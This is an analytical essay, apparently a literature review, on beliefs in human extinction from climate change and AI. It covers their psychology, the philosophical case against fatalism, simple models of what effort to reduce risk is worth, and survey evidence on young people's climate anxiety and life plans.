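Depression may lead a person to expect extinction, rather than the reverse. *Scoping review*, an overview of research on young people's climate anxiety, notes that depression and generalised anxiety disorder typically make the future look unrealistically bad. It also warns that fear of climate change isn't necessarily inappropriate, because the threat is real, so a doctor can't assume that a patient's pessimism is a symptom.

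The known links between low mood and climate anxiety are too weak for low mood to be the main explanation. *Developing and evaluating a situated psychometric instrument for assessing climate anxiety* found a correlation of 0.26 between climate anxiety and general anxiety, and only 0.15 between climate anxiety and depression. This means that depression scores account for about 2% of the differences in climate anxiety between people.

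It also matters whether distress or worry came first. *Disentangling Climate Worry and Psychological Distress* points out that most earlier studies could not show this because they questioned people only once. Several research teams have since used studies that follow people over time. *Association of youth climate worry with current and past mental health symptoms* (Vergunst, Prentice and colleagues, 2023) compared the symptoms of people in Canada at 15 and 17 with their worry about climate change at 23. *Does concern regarding climate change impact subsequent mental health?* tests the opposite direction, using a British group to see whether concern leads to later symptoms. These designs are good for studying worry, but they would not show that low mood makes extinction seem more likely, since people can worry more without changing their estimate of how likely it is. For AI, there is little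 evidence beyond Guingrich and Graziano's finding on loneliness.

### Are stories about the end of the world too attractive?

Predictions of doom have a long record of failure, and stories about the end of the world have always found an audience. Sceptics sometimes argue that this is reason enough to discount today's warnings, and the philosopher Neil Levy, in *Dreaming of the End of the World*, thinks they are partly right. People watch documentaries and follow the news partly for entertainment, so they may find a prediction of doom more convincing than the evidence justifies. Some become so absorbed in a story that they say they believe it when they don't.

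Levy proposes telling real believers from people who only say they believe by looking at what evidence persuades them and how they act. His example is the supposed Mayan prophecy that the world would end in December 2012. In an Ipsos poll that May, one in seven people around the world said the end was near, and 8% said it would come that December. Hardly any of them seem to have taken out large loans they expected never to repay. Even among the Millerites, a 19th-century American movement that expected the Second Coming, there are only a few reports of people abandoning their businesses.

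Levy suspects that some people enjoy predictions of climate breakdown in the same way. Climate scientists are different, because they have to defend their evidence against hostile and well-funded critics, and some are so anxious about the future that they decide not to have children. Levy also thinks it matters how many experts agree. Few experts were convinced when the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted mass starvation, and most scientific papers on climate change in the 1970s predicted warming, not the ice age that sceptics like to mention. He concludes that our taste for apocalypse does little to explain why climate scientists expect catastrophe. He says it is probably too soon to judge whether the same is true of experts who fear AI.

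This is a good defence of the scientists, but not of people who are confident that climate change will cause human extinction. The catastrophes Levy has in mind are flooded cities, mass displacement, conflict and food shortages, and extinction goes well beyond those.

Levy's test of behaviour also works better for some beliefs than for others. The Mayan prophecy had a date a few months away, but someone who gives AI a 30% chance of killing everyone by 2100 has no reason to run up debts, because they will most likely have to repay them. A fatalist has no reason to join a campaign. Many of the American voters who called extinction from AI likely but didn't count it among their main political issues may not have meant it, as Levy would suspect, but some could have. Passing the test only shows that someone is sincere. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic is evidence that he believes his warning,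 but not that the warning is correct.

The record of failure also needs careful interpretation, because it can contain only failed predictions of extinction. A correct one would have left nobody to look back on it. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods*, a book chapter on how to estimate such risks, quotes the astronomer Carl Sagan's remark that nobody can verify apocalyptic predictions by experiment, "at least not more than once". The failures are good evidence that past prophets were overconfident, especially those who gave dates, but poor evidence about a danger that didn't exist before.

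Such a frightening story may attract people because it gives them a part to play. Matthew Billet told DW that people can tolerate global threats better if they believe that their actions matter in the apocalypse and that a utopia will follow. That may describe some religious believers, but a fatalist about climate change believes neither.

AI may fit this pattern better because it comes with a promise of paradise. In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot (2026) describes the hope, which goes back to futurists such as Ray Kurzweil, that technology will mend the world and extend human life. A Religion News Service commentary discusses the writer Adam Becker's argument that predictions of destruction and salvation by superintelligence serve the same interests, since both make the technology sound enormously powerful. Becker may be right about who benefits, but that doesn't settle whether the technology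 is dangerous. Nobody has measured how much the appeal of the story adds to people's estimates of the risk.

### Is "excess" the right word?

Hardly any specialists would put the chance of extinction from climate change by 2100 anywhere near 50%, so something other than expert opinion must explain why some people confidently expect it. Some probably confuse catastrophe with extinction, which is easy to do because scientists do predict terrible harm. Distrust of governments may also contribute, since they have publicly missed their climate targets for decades.

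People who give a high estimate for AI may simply be deferring to experts. An estimate of 25% is in line with the median among the 59 leading figures in existential risk and AI safety who gave estimates in February 2026, and with the views of a sizeable minority of ordinary AI researchers. Neuroticism or a liking for disaster films isn't needed to explain why someone believes what a Nobel Prize winner or an Anthropic employee has said on the news.

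People who defer to experts can still go wrong if they hear from an unusual selection of them. Somebody who had come across only Geoffrey Hinton's 10%, Geoffrey Irving's 50% and Marcus Williams's 70% might reasonably settle on 50%, which is five times the median in AI Impacts' 2024 survey and ten times the median in its 2023 survey. News coverage probably favours experts with something startling to say. But few experts apart from Roman Yampolskiy are nearly certain of extinction, so the 17% of Americans who said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity must have got some of their confidence from somewhere else.

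Some critics apply the psychological explanations to the experts themselves. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* attributes experts' fears to general foreboding and motivated reasoning. *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a letter in the AI newsletter The Batch, argues that well-informed people have incentives to spread doom and that their scenarios owe more to science fiction than to science. These may be fair descriptions of some people, but low estimates can also have psychological causes. Astral Codex Ten suggests that superforecasters may give low estimates because nobody can collect a prize after the world has ended, and that specialists may be protecting their reputations (though the tournament's organisers tried to allow for such incentives). Explaining why someone holds a belief doesn't settle whether it is true, and it would be unfair to explain only the worried people's beliefs this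 way.

The public and experts tend to agree more about dangers both have seen. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* notes that their views of hurricanes and cyclones are often close, especially where such storms are a serious risk. People there learn every few years whether their fears were about right, but nobody can learn this way about extinction. For climate change, people can at least compare their fears with decades of measurements and a fairly settled expert view that extinction is unlikely. For AI, they have to choose between experts whose estimates differ by a factor of a hundred or more, and they may never find out if they chose wrong.

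## Does a high risk of extinction make effort pointless?

A high probability of human extinction doesn't by itself make trying to prevent it pointless, although some people who expect humanity to die out conclude that it does. Someone deciding whether to act needs to know how far action could change the probability, and they can't learn that from a forecast of 90%.

### The idle argument

The earliest surviving full version of this reasoning is in Cicero's *De Fato*, written in 44 BC and translated by H. Rackham in 1942. It argues that if you are sick, you are fated either to recover or not to recover, and whichever is fated will happen whether or not you call a doctor, so there is no point in calling one. Philosophers named this the idle argument because anyone who accepted it would never do anything. Cicero adds that someone could reach the same conclusion without the word "fate", by starting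 from the claim that "you will recover" has been either true or false from all eternity.

As Bailly explains in *CLAS 196/PHIL 196*, a set of university notes on Stoicism, critics used the argument against the Stoics, who believed that fate determines everything. If the Stoics were right, the critics said, effort would be unnecessary.

The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus replied that some events are fated only together with others. Socrates might be fated to die on a certain day whatever he does. But if Laius is fated to have a son, he must also be fated to sleep with a woman, and if Milo is fated to wrestle at Olympia, he must also be fated to have an opponent. In the same way, if the patient is fated to recover, the doctor's visit may be fated too, as one of the causes.

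This didn't settle the argument about fate. Carneades, a critic of the Stoics, argued that if earlier causes fix everything, nothing is in our power. Since something clearly is, he concluded that not everything happens by fate. *Alexander of Aphrodisias’ Lazy Arguments against Stoic Determinism* (2022) argues that one later version of the idle argument does succeed against Stoic determinism. But the patient's reasoning is wrong whether or not determinism is true, because "I will recover" doesn't imply "I would recover without a doctor".

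"Humanity will go extinct" doesn't imply "humanity would go extinct whatever people did" either. The forecast might be correct because people will fail to do something that would have saved them. Ben, the imaginary fatalist from the first section, doesn't make this mistake. He thinks climate change is just as likely to wipe out humanity if the world stops emitting tomorrow, so he treats extinction like the day of Socrates' death. He needs evidence about the climate to support his claim that stopping emissions wouldn't change the risk.

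### What an effort is worth

The value of an effort to prevent extinction is what is at stake multiplied by how much the effort lowers the chance of extinction. An effort that lowers the chance by one percentage point saves 80 million lives in expectation, counting only the roughly 8 billion people now alive. The number is the same whether the chance falls from 2% to 1% or from 90% to 89%.

The starting probability still matters if it affects how large a reduction people can achieve. Two simple models give different answers about this.

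In the proportional model, an effort cuts the risk by 1% of its original value. This would fit a safety measure that prevents one in every hundred catastrophes that would otherwise happen. If the risk is p, the reduction is 0.01 × p, which is 0.0001 when the risk is 1% and 0.005, or fifty times as much, when the risk is 50%.

In the log-odds model, effort matters most when the outcome could go either way. If the probability of extinction is p, the odds are p / (1 − p), so a 50% risk has odds of 1 and a 99% risk has odds of 99. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Lowering the log-odds by 0.01 cuts the odds by about 1% and the probability by about p × (1 − p) × 0.01, which is largest when p is 50%. Elections work roughly this way, since a day of canvassing is much more likely to change the result of a close race than one where a candidate leads by forty points.

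| Risk of extinction | Reduction, proportional model | Reduction, log-odds model |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 10% | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| 50% | 0.005 | 0.0025 |
| 90% | 0.009 | 0.0009 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |
| 99.99% | 0.01 | 0.000001 |

On the proportional model, a higher risk is always a stronger reason to act. The model probably overstates how much effort can achieve at the highest risks in the table. Cutting a 99% risk by 1% of itself brings it to 98.01%, which almost doubles humanity's chance of survival, from 1% to 1.99%. Someone who is pessimistic because a dozen difficult things all have to go right has little reason to expect a modest effort to improve the odds that much.

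The log-odds model suits that person better. On this model, effort loses value as extinction becomes more certain, but it is still worth as much at a 99% risk as at 1%. Anyone who thinks a 1% risk of extinction deserves serious work can't dismiss a 99% risk just because it is high. Giving up becomes defensible only much closer to certainty. At 99.99%, the effort achieves 1/2,500 as much as at 50%. It would still save about 8,000 lives in expectation, though the same work might save more people elsewhere.

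Being that close to certain is also hard to justify. Suppose someone's reasoning leads to 99.99%, but they admit a 10% chance that the reasoning is wrong and the true risk is 50%. Their overall estimate falls only to about 95%, but the expected benefit of the effort rises about 250 times. Nearly all of that benefit comes from the possibility that they are mistaken.

Both models assume that effort does something, which Ben denies.

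Someone who gives a middling estimate can hold a view close to Ben's. Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026) raises this problem for humanity's chances of a very good future, and it seems to apply to extinction as well. Someone might say 50% because they can't tell whether AI is 99% or 1% likely to kill everyone. On the log-odds model, an effort lowers the risk by about 0.0001 in either case, which is 25 times less than if the risk really were 50%. The public may be uncertain in this way because experts disagree about whether people can control advanced AI at all.

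### Does pessimism shrink the stakes?

In the formula, the stakes are fixed, but they may depend on the risk. *High risk, low reward* (Thorstad, 2023) argues that, contrary to what most people assume, a high risk of extinction makes preventing it less valuable. If humanity faces a 20% risk in this century and in every later one, it probably won't last long even if it survives this one.

*High risk, low reward* starts with a model in which every century of human existence has the same value and carries the same risk. Humanity's expected future is worth only four centuries if that risk is 20%, but nearly a thousand if it is 0.1%. In this model, halving this century's risk from 20% to 10% has the same value as halving it from 2% to 1%. The first change cuts the risk by ten times as many percentage points, but the future it protects is worth a tenth as much. A given cut in percentage points is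 therefore worth a hundred times less when the risk is 20% than when it is 0.2%.

These results depend on the risk staying high. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every century after that. Under Thorstad's formula, a cut of one percentage point this century is then worth ten centuries of human existence. If the risk stayed at 20% forever, the same cut would be worth five years. Many people who worry about extinction think the danger is temporary, because humanity will either destroy itself with new technologies or learn to manage them. Thorstad doubts there is good evidence for this. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to him on the EA Forum, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it would be overconfident to assign a very high or very low probability to humans surviving for a billion years.

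Thorstad disputes the claim that preventing extinction is astronomically more important than, say, reducing poverty, but he isn't defending fatalism. Even in his simple model, halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human existence, an enormous amount by ordinary standards. People alive today would also benefit from surviving, however short the future after them might be.

### "My share is too small to matter"

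Hardly anyone acting alone could lower the log-odds of extinction by 0.01, so a person might accept this arithmetic and still see no reason to do anything.

One reply is that even a tiny reduction in the risk can be worth the effort, because so many lives are at stake. Imagine that all 8 billion people, working together, could lower the chance of extinction by ten percentage points. One person's average share of that reduction would be about 1 in 80 billion. With 8 billion lives at stake, that share would save a tenth of a life in expectation. The size of the population cancels out, because a larger population makes each share smaller and the number of lives at stake larger in the same proportion. Most people would give up a few evenings for a one-in-ten chance of saving a stranger's life, though perhaps not a whole career.

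The expected benefit can also be too small to justify the effort. Thorstad considers an action that lowers the risk of extinction by one trillionth. Counting only people now alive, that is worth less than a hundredth of a life, and he suggests that lifting several people out of poverty may do more good. So the objection is sometimes right, but a person can't tell when just from how small their share is. They also have to estimate what their action would achieve and what else they could do with the time.

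Another version of the objection is that most contributions achieve nothing. A government either signs a treaty or doesn't, and one more letter from a voter almost never changes the decision. But if nobody knows how much support a treaty needs, each supporter has some chance of deciding the outcome, and the benefit would then be very large. This reply fails when the campaign is obviously far from succeeding or has already won.

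This argument depends little on how likely extinction is. One person's contribution is just as small when the risk is 1%, and someone who stays at home for this reason may still believe that governments could solve the problem.

### Harm by degrees and harm at a threshold

Cutting emissions would be worthwhile even if climate change could not cause extinction. The harm increases with warming, so a world that warms by 2.1°C will have fewer deadly heatwaves and failed harvests than one that warms by 2.8°C. Missing a target such as 1.5°C doesn't cancel the benefit of stopping at 1.7°C. Even Ben has a reason to want lower emissions, because if humanity does die out in 2200, several generations will live with the heat before then.

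It is easy to see why fatalism about AI would be tempting. People usually describe extinction from AI as a threshold event. Either developers lose control of a sufficiently powerful system or they don't, and safety work that falls just short may save nobody. A few companies and governments also make most of the important decisions. An ordinary person can turn down the heating and know that slightly less carbon dioxide enters the air, but can't do anything similar about a system that a company on another continent is training.

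But the threshold is a weaker reason to give up than it seems. Nobody knows how much safety work is enough, so each improvement raises the chance of having done enough, even if the final result is all or nothing. Each year of delay also has value, since it gives everyone another year of life and researchers another year to prevent the catastrophe. Having few decision-makers makes most people feel powerless, but it also means that a campaign has fewer people to persuade. Changing the policies of five companies may be easier than changing how billions of people travel, eat and heat their homes, or it may be harder if those companies are racing one another.

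The two risks also differ less than these descriptions suggest. Climate change has thresholds too, such as the loss of an ice sheet. Many harms from AI, including fraud, surveillance and lost jobs, come in degrees, and a law could reduce them even if it did nothing about extinction.

### "Death with Dignity"

The best-known case for making an effort when doom seems almost certain comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). On 1 April 2022 he published a post announcing the institute's new strategy, "Death with Dignity". He thought humanity was very likely to die because alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, was extremely hard and nobody had a plausible plan for solving it. Some readers took the post as a joke because of its date. *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*,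 a critical reply, points out that he had been saying much the same on other days.

Despite the title, the post argues against giving up. Yudkowsky measures dignity by humanity's log-odds of survival, so an action is dignified if it improves those odds, however bad they remain. A project that doubles the odds earns one "bit" of dignity, whether it raises the chance of survival from one in a million to two in a million or from one in three to one in two.

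This gives a pessimist something achievable to aim for, but it doesn't measure how much good the project does. The second improvement in that example adds more than 160,000 times as much to the probability of survival as the first. Yudkowsky seems to recognise the difference. He wrote that he had worked hardest, and partly burned himself out, when he thought the chance of survival was nearer 50%, and that he was now trying a little less hard, as the log-odds model implies he should. He continues because his pessimism might be wrong in some unexpected way, and people could take advantage of that only if they had already prepared.

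Yudkowsky also warns against relying entirely on a hopeful assumption. A researcher might reason that a scheme has to work because everyone will die otherwise, and then ignore the evidence against it. Someone who makes three such assumptions, each with a 10% chance of being true, is planning for a world with a one in a thousand chance of being real. Yudkowsky thinks desperate schemes usually do harm, and he rejects the idea that the threat of extinction justifies lying to the public or breaking ordinary ethical rules. These warnings are a useful addition to the formula because an effort can also raise the risk.

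*Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* accepts the strategy but argues that the slogan will put people off, since "dying with dignity" normally refers to terminally ill people who have stopped fighting death. The reply suggests "playing to your outs" instead. In the card game Magic: The Gathering, this means working out which cards could still win a losing game and planning for drawing one of them. Its author had recently spoken to a leading alignment researcher whose motivation had suffered from hearing Yudkowsky say that every plan would fail.

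Readers of the reply found problems with the card game too. A player knows what is in the deck, but nobody knows all the ways humanity might survive. People who think they have found the only way to survive may take reckless risks and ruin chances they hadn't noticed. One reader imagined a hundred people following the advice separately and interfering with one another. The two sides were mostly arguing about motivation, and they had little evidence beyond how each phrase made them and their friends feel.

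Other critics reject the premise. Few specialists are nearly certain that AI will cause extinction, and someone who puts the chance at 10% doesn't need a special philosophy for hopeless situations. But Yudkowsky's position shows that a real person, not just a hypothetical one, can be extremely pessimistic without being fatalistic. His institute, MIRI, didn't give up either, and said in its 2024 strategy that policy and communications would probably be a higher priority than research from then on.

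## What do doom beliefs do to wellbeing and life plans?

People who expect a climate catastrophe tend to be more distressed than those who don't, and many say it makes them hesitant to have children or unsure whether their education will matter. It is much less clear that the belief causes the distress, or that many people act on their doubts. Nearly all the evidence concerns climate change, and most of it comes from one-time surveys of people under 30.

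### The ten-country survey

The best-known survey is *Climate anxiety in children and young people and their beliefs about government* (Hickman, Marks and colleagues, 2021). In May and June 2021, the researchers questioned 10,000 people aged 16 to 25, 1,000 from each of ten countries. They recruited through a market-research company's online panel and told people the survey's length but not its topic, which should have stopped it from attracting mainly people who care about the climate. They weighted the answers to match each country's young people by age, gender and region.

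Overall, 59% of respondents were very or extremely worried about climate change, and 56% said it made them think humanity is doomed. More than 45% said their feelings about it harmed their daily life, and 39% said it made them hesitant to have children. Answers varied a good deal between countries, as these six show.

| Country | Very or extremely worried | "Humanity is doomed" | Hesitant to have children | Daily life affected |
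|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philippines | 84% | 73% | 47% | 74% |
| India | 68% | 74% | 41% | 74% |
| France | 58% | 48% | 37% | 35% |
| Nigeria | 51% | 42% | 23% | 66% |
| UK | 49% | 51% | 38% | 28% |
| US | 46% | 46% | 36% | 26% |

About half of Nigerians and half of Britons were very or extremely worried. Britons were more likely to think humanity doomed and to hesitate about having children, but Nigerians were more than twice as likely to say their feelings harmed their daily life. So a country's level of doom belief is a poor guide to how many of its people are struggling. Within the US, 46% thought humanity was doomed and only 26% reported any harm to daily life, so at least four in ten of those who thought humanity was doomed did not report such harm.

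Respondents were also angry with governments. About 65% said governments were failing young people, and 31% said governments could be trusted on climate change. People who felt more betrayed by governments tended to have more negative thoughts about the climate (a correlation of 0.47, where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one). Among people with the same level of worry, the correlation was 0.32.

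Hickman and colleagues argue from this that government inaction contributes to young people's distress. They may be right, but a correlation can't show it, because people who already feel hopeless may judge governments more harshly. Another of their results fits the argument badly. People who felt more reassured by governments were more likely to say their feelings harmed their daily life (0.21), and people who thought worse of governments' efforts were slightly less likely to say so (−0.1). Differences between countries might explain this. In India, for instance, half of respondents trusted governments on climate change and 74% reported harm to daily life.

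### Problems with the questions and the sample

The 45% figure for daily life covers a very wide range of problems. Hickman and colleagues' questionnaire asked for a single yes or no on whether feelings about climate change affected at least one of nine things: eating, concentrating, work, school, sleeping, spending time in nature, playing, having fun and relationships. Someone who sometimes loses sleep after watching the news would give the same answer as someone who has dropped out of school.

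The question about doom has a similar problem. It asked "Does climate change make you think any of the following?" and listed seven thoughts, all negative. Some people tend to say yes to whatever a survey suggests, and yes-or-no questions make this worse. The researchers acknowledge the risk but think a "prefer not to say" option reduced it. They also point out that people agreed with negative statements more often than with positive ones. Only 31% said climate change made them feel optimistic. This is reasonable evidence that people didn't just agree with everything, but it doesn't show what they meant by "doomed".

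The sample was not fully representative either, because people needed internet access and in some cases English to take part. This probably matters more in Nigeria or India than in Finland. Avaaz, a campaigning organisation, funded the survey and arranged the data collection but had no role in the analysis.

The survey didn't measure mental health, which is the most serious gap in its evidence on how doom beliefs affect wellbeing. The published correlations also combine all seven negative thoughts into one score, so they don't show whether people who thought humanity was doomed were worse off than people who only found the future frightening.

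### Later surveys

In 2023, several of the same researchers ran a larger survey, again funded by Avaaz, of 15,793 people aged 16 to 25 in the United States (Lewandowski, Clayton and colleagues, 2024, *Climate emotions, thoughts, and plans among US adolescents and young adults*). Of these, 63% said that humanity is doomed, 52% were hesitant to have children and 38% reported harm to daily life. All three figures were well above the American results from 2021.

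The two surveys used different answer scales, so their results don't establish that American despair grew quickly. In 2021 people answered yes or no. In 2023 they said how much climate change made them think each thing, and the researchers counted everyone who answered "moderately" or more. A person with mild doubts about having children might say "no" on the first scale and "moderately" on the second. The question about worry used a similar scale in both years, and the share who were very or extremely worried rose from 46% to 58%. That is better evidence of a real increase, though the surveys also recruited people differently.

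The 2023 survey had stricter quality checks, which removed people who failed an attention test, gave the same answer all the way down a list or contradicted themselves. The figures were still high after these checks, so careless answers probably don't explain them. Among respondents old enough to vote, majorities of both Democrats (72%) and Republicans (51%) said that humanity is doomed.

Athabasca University's *Climate change taking toll on teen mental health, study finds* describes a survey of 800 Canadians aged 13 to 18. In it, 37% said climate change was affecting their mental health, similar to the 43% of older Americans who said so in Lewandowski's study. Both figures are self-reported, and people may misjudge what is making them unhappy.

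Surveys about anxiety alone will miss part of the distress young people feel about climate change. Simon Fraser University's *More than eco-anxiety* (2026) describes a review led by Judy Wu of 48 studies in which people up to the age of 19 talked about climate change at least partly in their own words. They spoke of grief for disappearing species and landscapes, guilt about things such as eating meat, and eco-paralysis when their own efforts seemed insignificant. Some also found hope, often through local action with other people. Wu says that anger, apathy and betrayal come up more often in interviews and focus groups than in survey answers.

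Maya Gislason, who co-wrote the review, says her young child came home from school with drawings of a green Earth in 2020 and a burning one in 2050, and asked, "How old will I be when I die in 2050?" This is an anecdote, but it shows a doom belief about as clearly as anything in the surveys, because the child expected to die in a specific year.

Fatalism seems to vary with place and time. *Investigating perspectives and emotions on climate change among children and adolescents in San Cristóbal, Galápagos* found that children there often made fatalistic remarks, whereas a Swedish study from 2009 found little fatalism among adolescents and young adults. The studies were thirteen years apart and took place in very different surroundings, so either time or place could explain the difference.

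### Worry, impairment and illness

Someone can worry about climate change every day and still sleep, study and see friends, so researchers have tried to measure climate anxiety with longer questionnaires. On the most widely used, the Climate Anxiety Scale, people rate how often they have experiences such as brooding over climate change or finding that it interferes with their lives, from 1 ("never") to 5 ("almost always"). On another, the Hogg Eco-Anxiety Scale, they report how often such problems have bothered them in the past two weeks, much as patients might when a doctor screens them for an anxiety disorder.

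*A systematic review and meta-analysis on the relationship of eco-emotions* (Rana, Morris and colleagues, 2026) covered 59 studies that used these and other scales, mostly with university students in rich countries. In most studies that used the Climate Anxiety Scale, the average score was towards the bottom of the range, though it was higher in some places that had recently had climate-related disasters. These low averages suggest that frequent, intrusive climate anxiety is less common than a headline figure of 45% implies. But neither scale has an agreed score above which a person counts as ill, so nobody can say what share of young people have climate anxiety in a medical sense.

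People with more climate anxiety tend to have worse mental health. Rana and colleagues pooled the studies and found moderate correlations with general anxiety (0.34), stress (0.30) and depression (0.29). A correlation of 0.29 means that climate anxiety accounts for about 8% of the differences in depression between people. The results varied so much between studies that a new one could plausibly find no link with depression.

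*Climate Anxiety Among Undergraduates at an R1 University in the United States* (Watt, 2026) found the same pattern in a survey of 547 students at a large university in the Mountain West. Climate anxiety rose almost in proportion to scores on the GAD-7, a standard screening questionnaire for anxiety. The study also treats those scores as a measure of depression, although the questions are about anxiety. Students who came across climate information more often, especially online and in class, were more anxious about the climate. Their choice of degree didn't predict their anxiety, although environmental studies students had somewhat higher scores on average.

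Studies like this can't separate a specific fear from a general tendency to worry. A student who worries about exams, money and health will probably worry about the climate as well, and would score highly on both questionnaires even if climate change had not affected their mental health.

### Which comes first?

Doom beliefs might make people depressed, or depression might make the future look hopeless. To tell which comes first, researchers need to survey the same people at least twice.

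In *Estimating the impacts of climate distress amongst an Australian youth population*, Gordon, Bower and colleagues (2026) surveyed 323 Australians, aged about 20, in 2020 and again in 2021. Participants rated how often thinking about climate change made them feel each of 12 emotions, including hopelessness and fear, which gave a distress score from 0 to 36. People with higher climate distress had more symptoms of depression and stress. They did not have significantly more anxiety, worse sleep or heavier drinking, and they had slightly fewer problems with drugs.

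The effect on depression was small. A person who scored 10 points higher on climate distress would be expected to score about one point higher on a depression scale that runs from 0 to 42. The researchers found no sign that poor mental health in 2020 led to more climate distress in 2021.

This is some evidence that climate distress makes people more depressed, but it is weaker than it seems. The main analysis compares people's distress with the depressive symptoms they reported in the same survey, so it doesn't show that the distress came first. With only 323 people, the study could easily have missed a modest effect of depression on climate distress. Participants had also just lived through Australia's worst fire season and were living through the Covid-19 pandemic, and nearly two thirds had at least mild symptoms of depression at the start. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that something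 they didn't measure, such as how much climate news people saw, could explain the link.

Interviews with 27 British students suggest that low mood is part of the explanation. Kaya, Hawkins and McCabe (2025), in *Views on climate change, climate action and mental health, in young people*, found that the 11 students with many symptoms of depression were more pessimistic about preventing climate change than the other 16. But one student with few symptoms also wondered what the point of going on was if the future would be so bad, so despair about the climate isn't limited to people who are already depressed.

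A much larger English study shows how hard such links are to interpret. *Linkages between socioeconomic inequalities, pro-environmental behaviours, climate change concerns and experiences* (Olsen, Niedzwiedz and colleagues, 2025) analysed answers from 24,950 people in 2018 and 2019. Those who wished they did more for the environment were more distressed and less satisfied with life than those who were happy with what they did. Neither how much people actually did nor living in an area that had flooded was linked to their wellbeing. Guilt about the environment may make people unhappy, but it is equally possible that unhappy people are dissatisfied with most things, including what they do for the environment.

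None of these studies isolates the belief in human extinction. At most, they support the conclusion that distress about climate change probably makes some people's mental health a little worse, and that poor mental health probably makes some people more distressed about climate change.

### Is the distress a sane response?

Many researchers who study climate anxiety insist that it is not an illness. Caroline Hickman, who co-led the ten-country survey, called young people's distress mentally healthy when she presented the results. According to The New Republic, she argued that the world really is becoming more frightening and said, "I would worry about people not having this response". On this view, doctors are wrong to treat the anxiety as a symptom, and governments should deal with its cause.

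Worry about climate change seems reasonable, but that doesn't make every belief behind it accurate. It is reasonable to fear lethal heatwaves and failed harvests. Hardly any specialists think climate change will kill everyone, though, so a young person who is nearly certain it will may be more afraid than the evidence warrants.

A sane response can also need treatment. Grief is normal, but a bereaved person who hasn't slept or eaten properly for months needs help, even though the grief has a real cause. Similarly, Emma Lawrance and Jessica Newberry Le Vay of Imperial College London told Anadolu that eco-anxiety is generally an understandable response to the climate crisis but can become harmful when it interferes with daily life.

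*Children and youth in the climate crisis* cites a survey by the Royal College of Psychiatrists in which 57% of child and adolescent psychiatrists said they had seen young people distressed about the climate and the environment. The figure doesn't show how many patients there were, because a psychiatrist who had seen only one would count. *Hope and Fear*, a study of adolescents in Northern California, cites research linking distress about climate change with suicidal thoughts among young Californians. This link doesn't show that one caused the other, but it is a reason for anyone who treats a young person to ask about both.

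The people who provide treatment are often unsure what to do. In *‘There’s no helpline’*, a study of how mental health services could respond, counsellors had many suggestions but felt overwhelmed by the subject, and one called it "an unknown land". A counsellor in another group said the subject wasn't coming up in sessions at all. Bhupati, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Nature-Based and Community-Level Responses to Climate Distress in Young People*, note that responses so far have mainly been formal, psychological and aimed at individuals, an approach that may be better suited to people who can't function than to those who are frightened but coping.

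### Hesitating is not the same as deciding

The surveys record doubts about the future rather than decisions. Someone who is hesitant to have children at 19 may have two by 35. In the 2021 survey, more people thought humanity was doomed than were hesitant to have children, so at least three in ten of those who thought it was doomed did not say they were hesitant. Some of them may see no conflict between believing this and having children. Others may not have meant "doomed" literally, or may never have wanted children and so had nothing to hesitate about.

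Climate change is also only one of many things people consider when deciding whether to have children. The surveys asked whether it makes them hesitant, but not whether it matters more to them than money, housing or finding a partner. To find out whether doom beliefs reduce births, researchers would have to ask young adults about their beliefs and check ten or fifteen years later which of them had become parents.

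The evidence on education and careers has the same limits. In the 2023 survey, 60% of young Americans said climate change made them question whether the work they put into their education would matter, and 58% said the same about their job or career. But more than half of the sample were students at the time, so they had evidently not given up on education yet, although some may have been putting less effort into it.

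### The evidence on AI is much thinner

There seems to be no survey about AI comparable to the ten-country one, and no study that has tracked how mental health or plans change in people who expect AI to kill everyone. Most of the existing data are about other attitudes and fears. Guingrich and Graziano's study of loneliness and neuroticism concerned attitudes to AI in general. The students who told interviewers that "we are doomed" feared becoming useless, so their distress, though it may be real and serious, isn't evidence about the fear of extinction.

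The only evidence about people who work on AI safety is anecdotal, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky's partial burnout and an alignment researcher whose pessimism hurt his motivation. These anecdotes show that the work can be hard on people, but not whether safety researchers are more distressed than cancer researchers or others who work long hours on difficult problems.

The same caution applies to reports of people who leave university or stop paying into a pension because of AI. These cases show that beliefs about AI can change people's life plans, but not how often this happens, because news stories rarely cover students who fear AI and finish their degrees anyway. The reason for the decision also matters, since a student who drops out because they think AI will soon do every job still expects to be alive afterwards, unlike someone who fears extinction.

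Climate anxiety is moderately linked to general anxiety, and the same is probably true of anxiety about AI, because people who worry a lot tend to worry about many things. Other climate findings may not apply to AI. Climate distress comes partly from fires and floods that people have seen, whereas they can only imagine extinction from AI. A therapist can also tell a patient that very few specialists expect climate change to wipe out humanity. There is no settled expert view to offer a patient who fears extinction from AI, and the patient may point out that a Nobel Prize winner thinks a 10% chance of it within a decade is not unreasonable.

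### Saving and studying under a 1% yearly risk

Suppose a 25-year-old thinks humanity has a 1% chance of going extinct each year, and wonders whether to save for retirement at 65. By that estimate, the chance of getting through each year is 99%, so the chance of being alive to use the money 40 years later is 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%, ignoring all other causes of death.

If they save $1,000 and it grows by 3% a year after inflation, it will be worth about $3,260 after 40 years. Multiplying that by the chance that they will be alive to spend it gives an expected value of about $2,180, still more than twice what they put in. The expected value falls quickly as the yearly risk rises.

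| Yearly risk of extinction | Chance of surviving 40 years | Expected value of $1,000 saved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 96% | $3,130 |
| 1% | 67% | $2,180 |
| 5% | 13% | $420 |
| 10% | 1.5% | $50 |

The expected value falls below the original $1,000 when the yearly risk is above about 2.9%. Even then, saving something could make sense. A person with no savings may be poor for decades if the world survives, while a saver who dies at 50 with everyone else has only missed out on some spending.

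A 1% yearly risk is also much higher than most experts' estimates. If it continued until 2100, the total chance of extinction would be about 52%. For someone who puts the chance at 10% by 2100 and spreads it evenly over the years, the chance that extinction won't come before they retire is 94%. If they think all of that 10% falls within the next decade, the figure is 90%. Neither estimate gives them much of a reason to give up a pension. Someone who agrees with Marcus Williams's reported figure of 70% within three years has a stronger reason.

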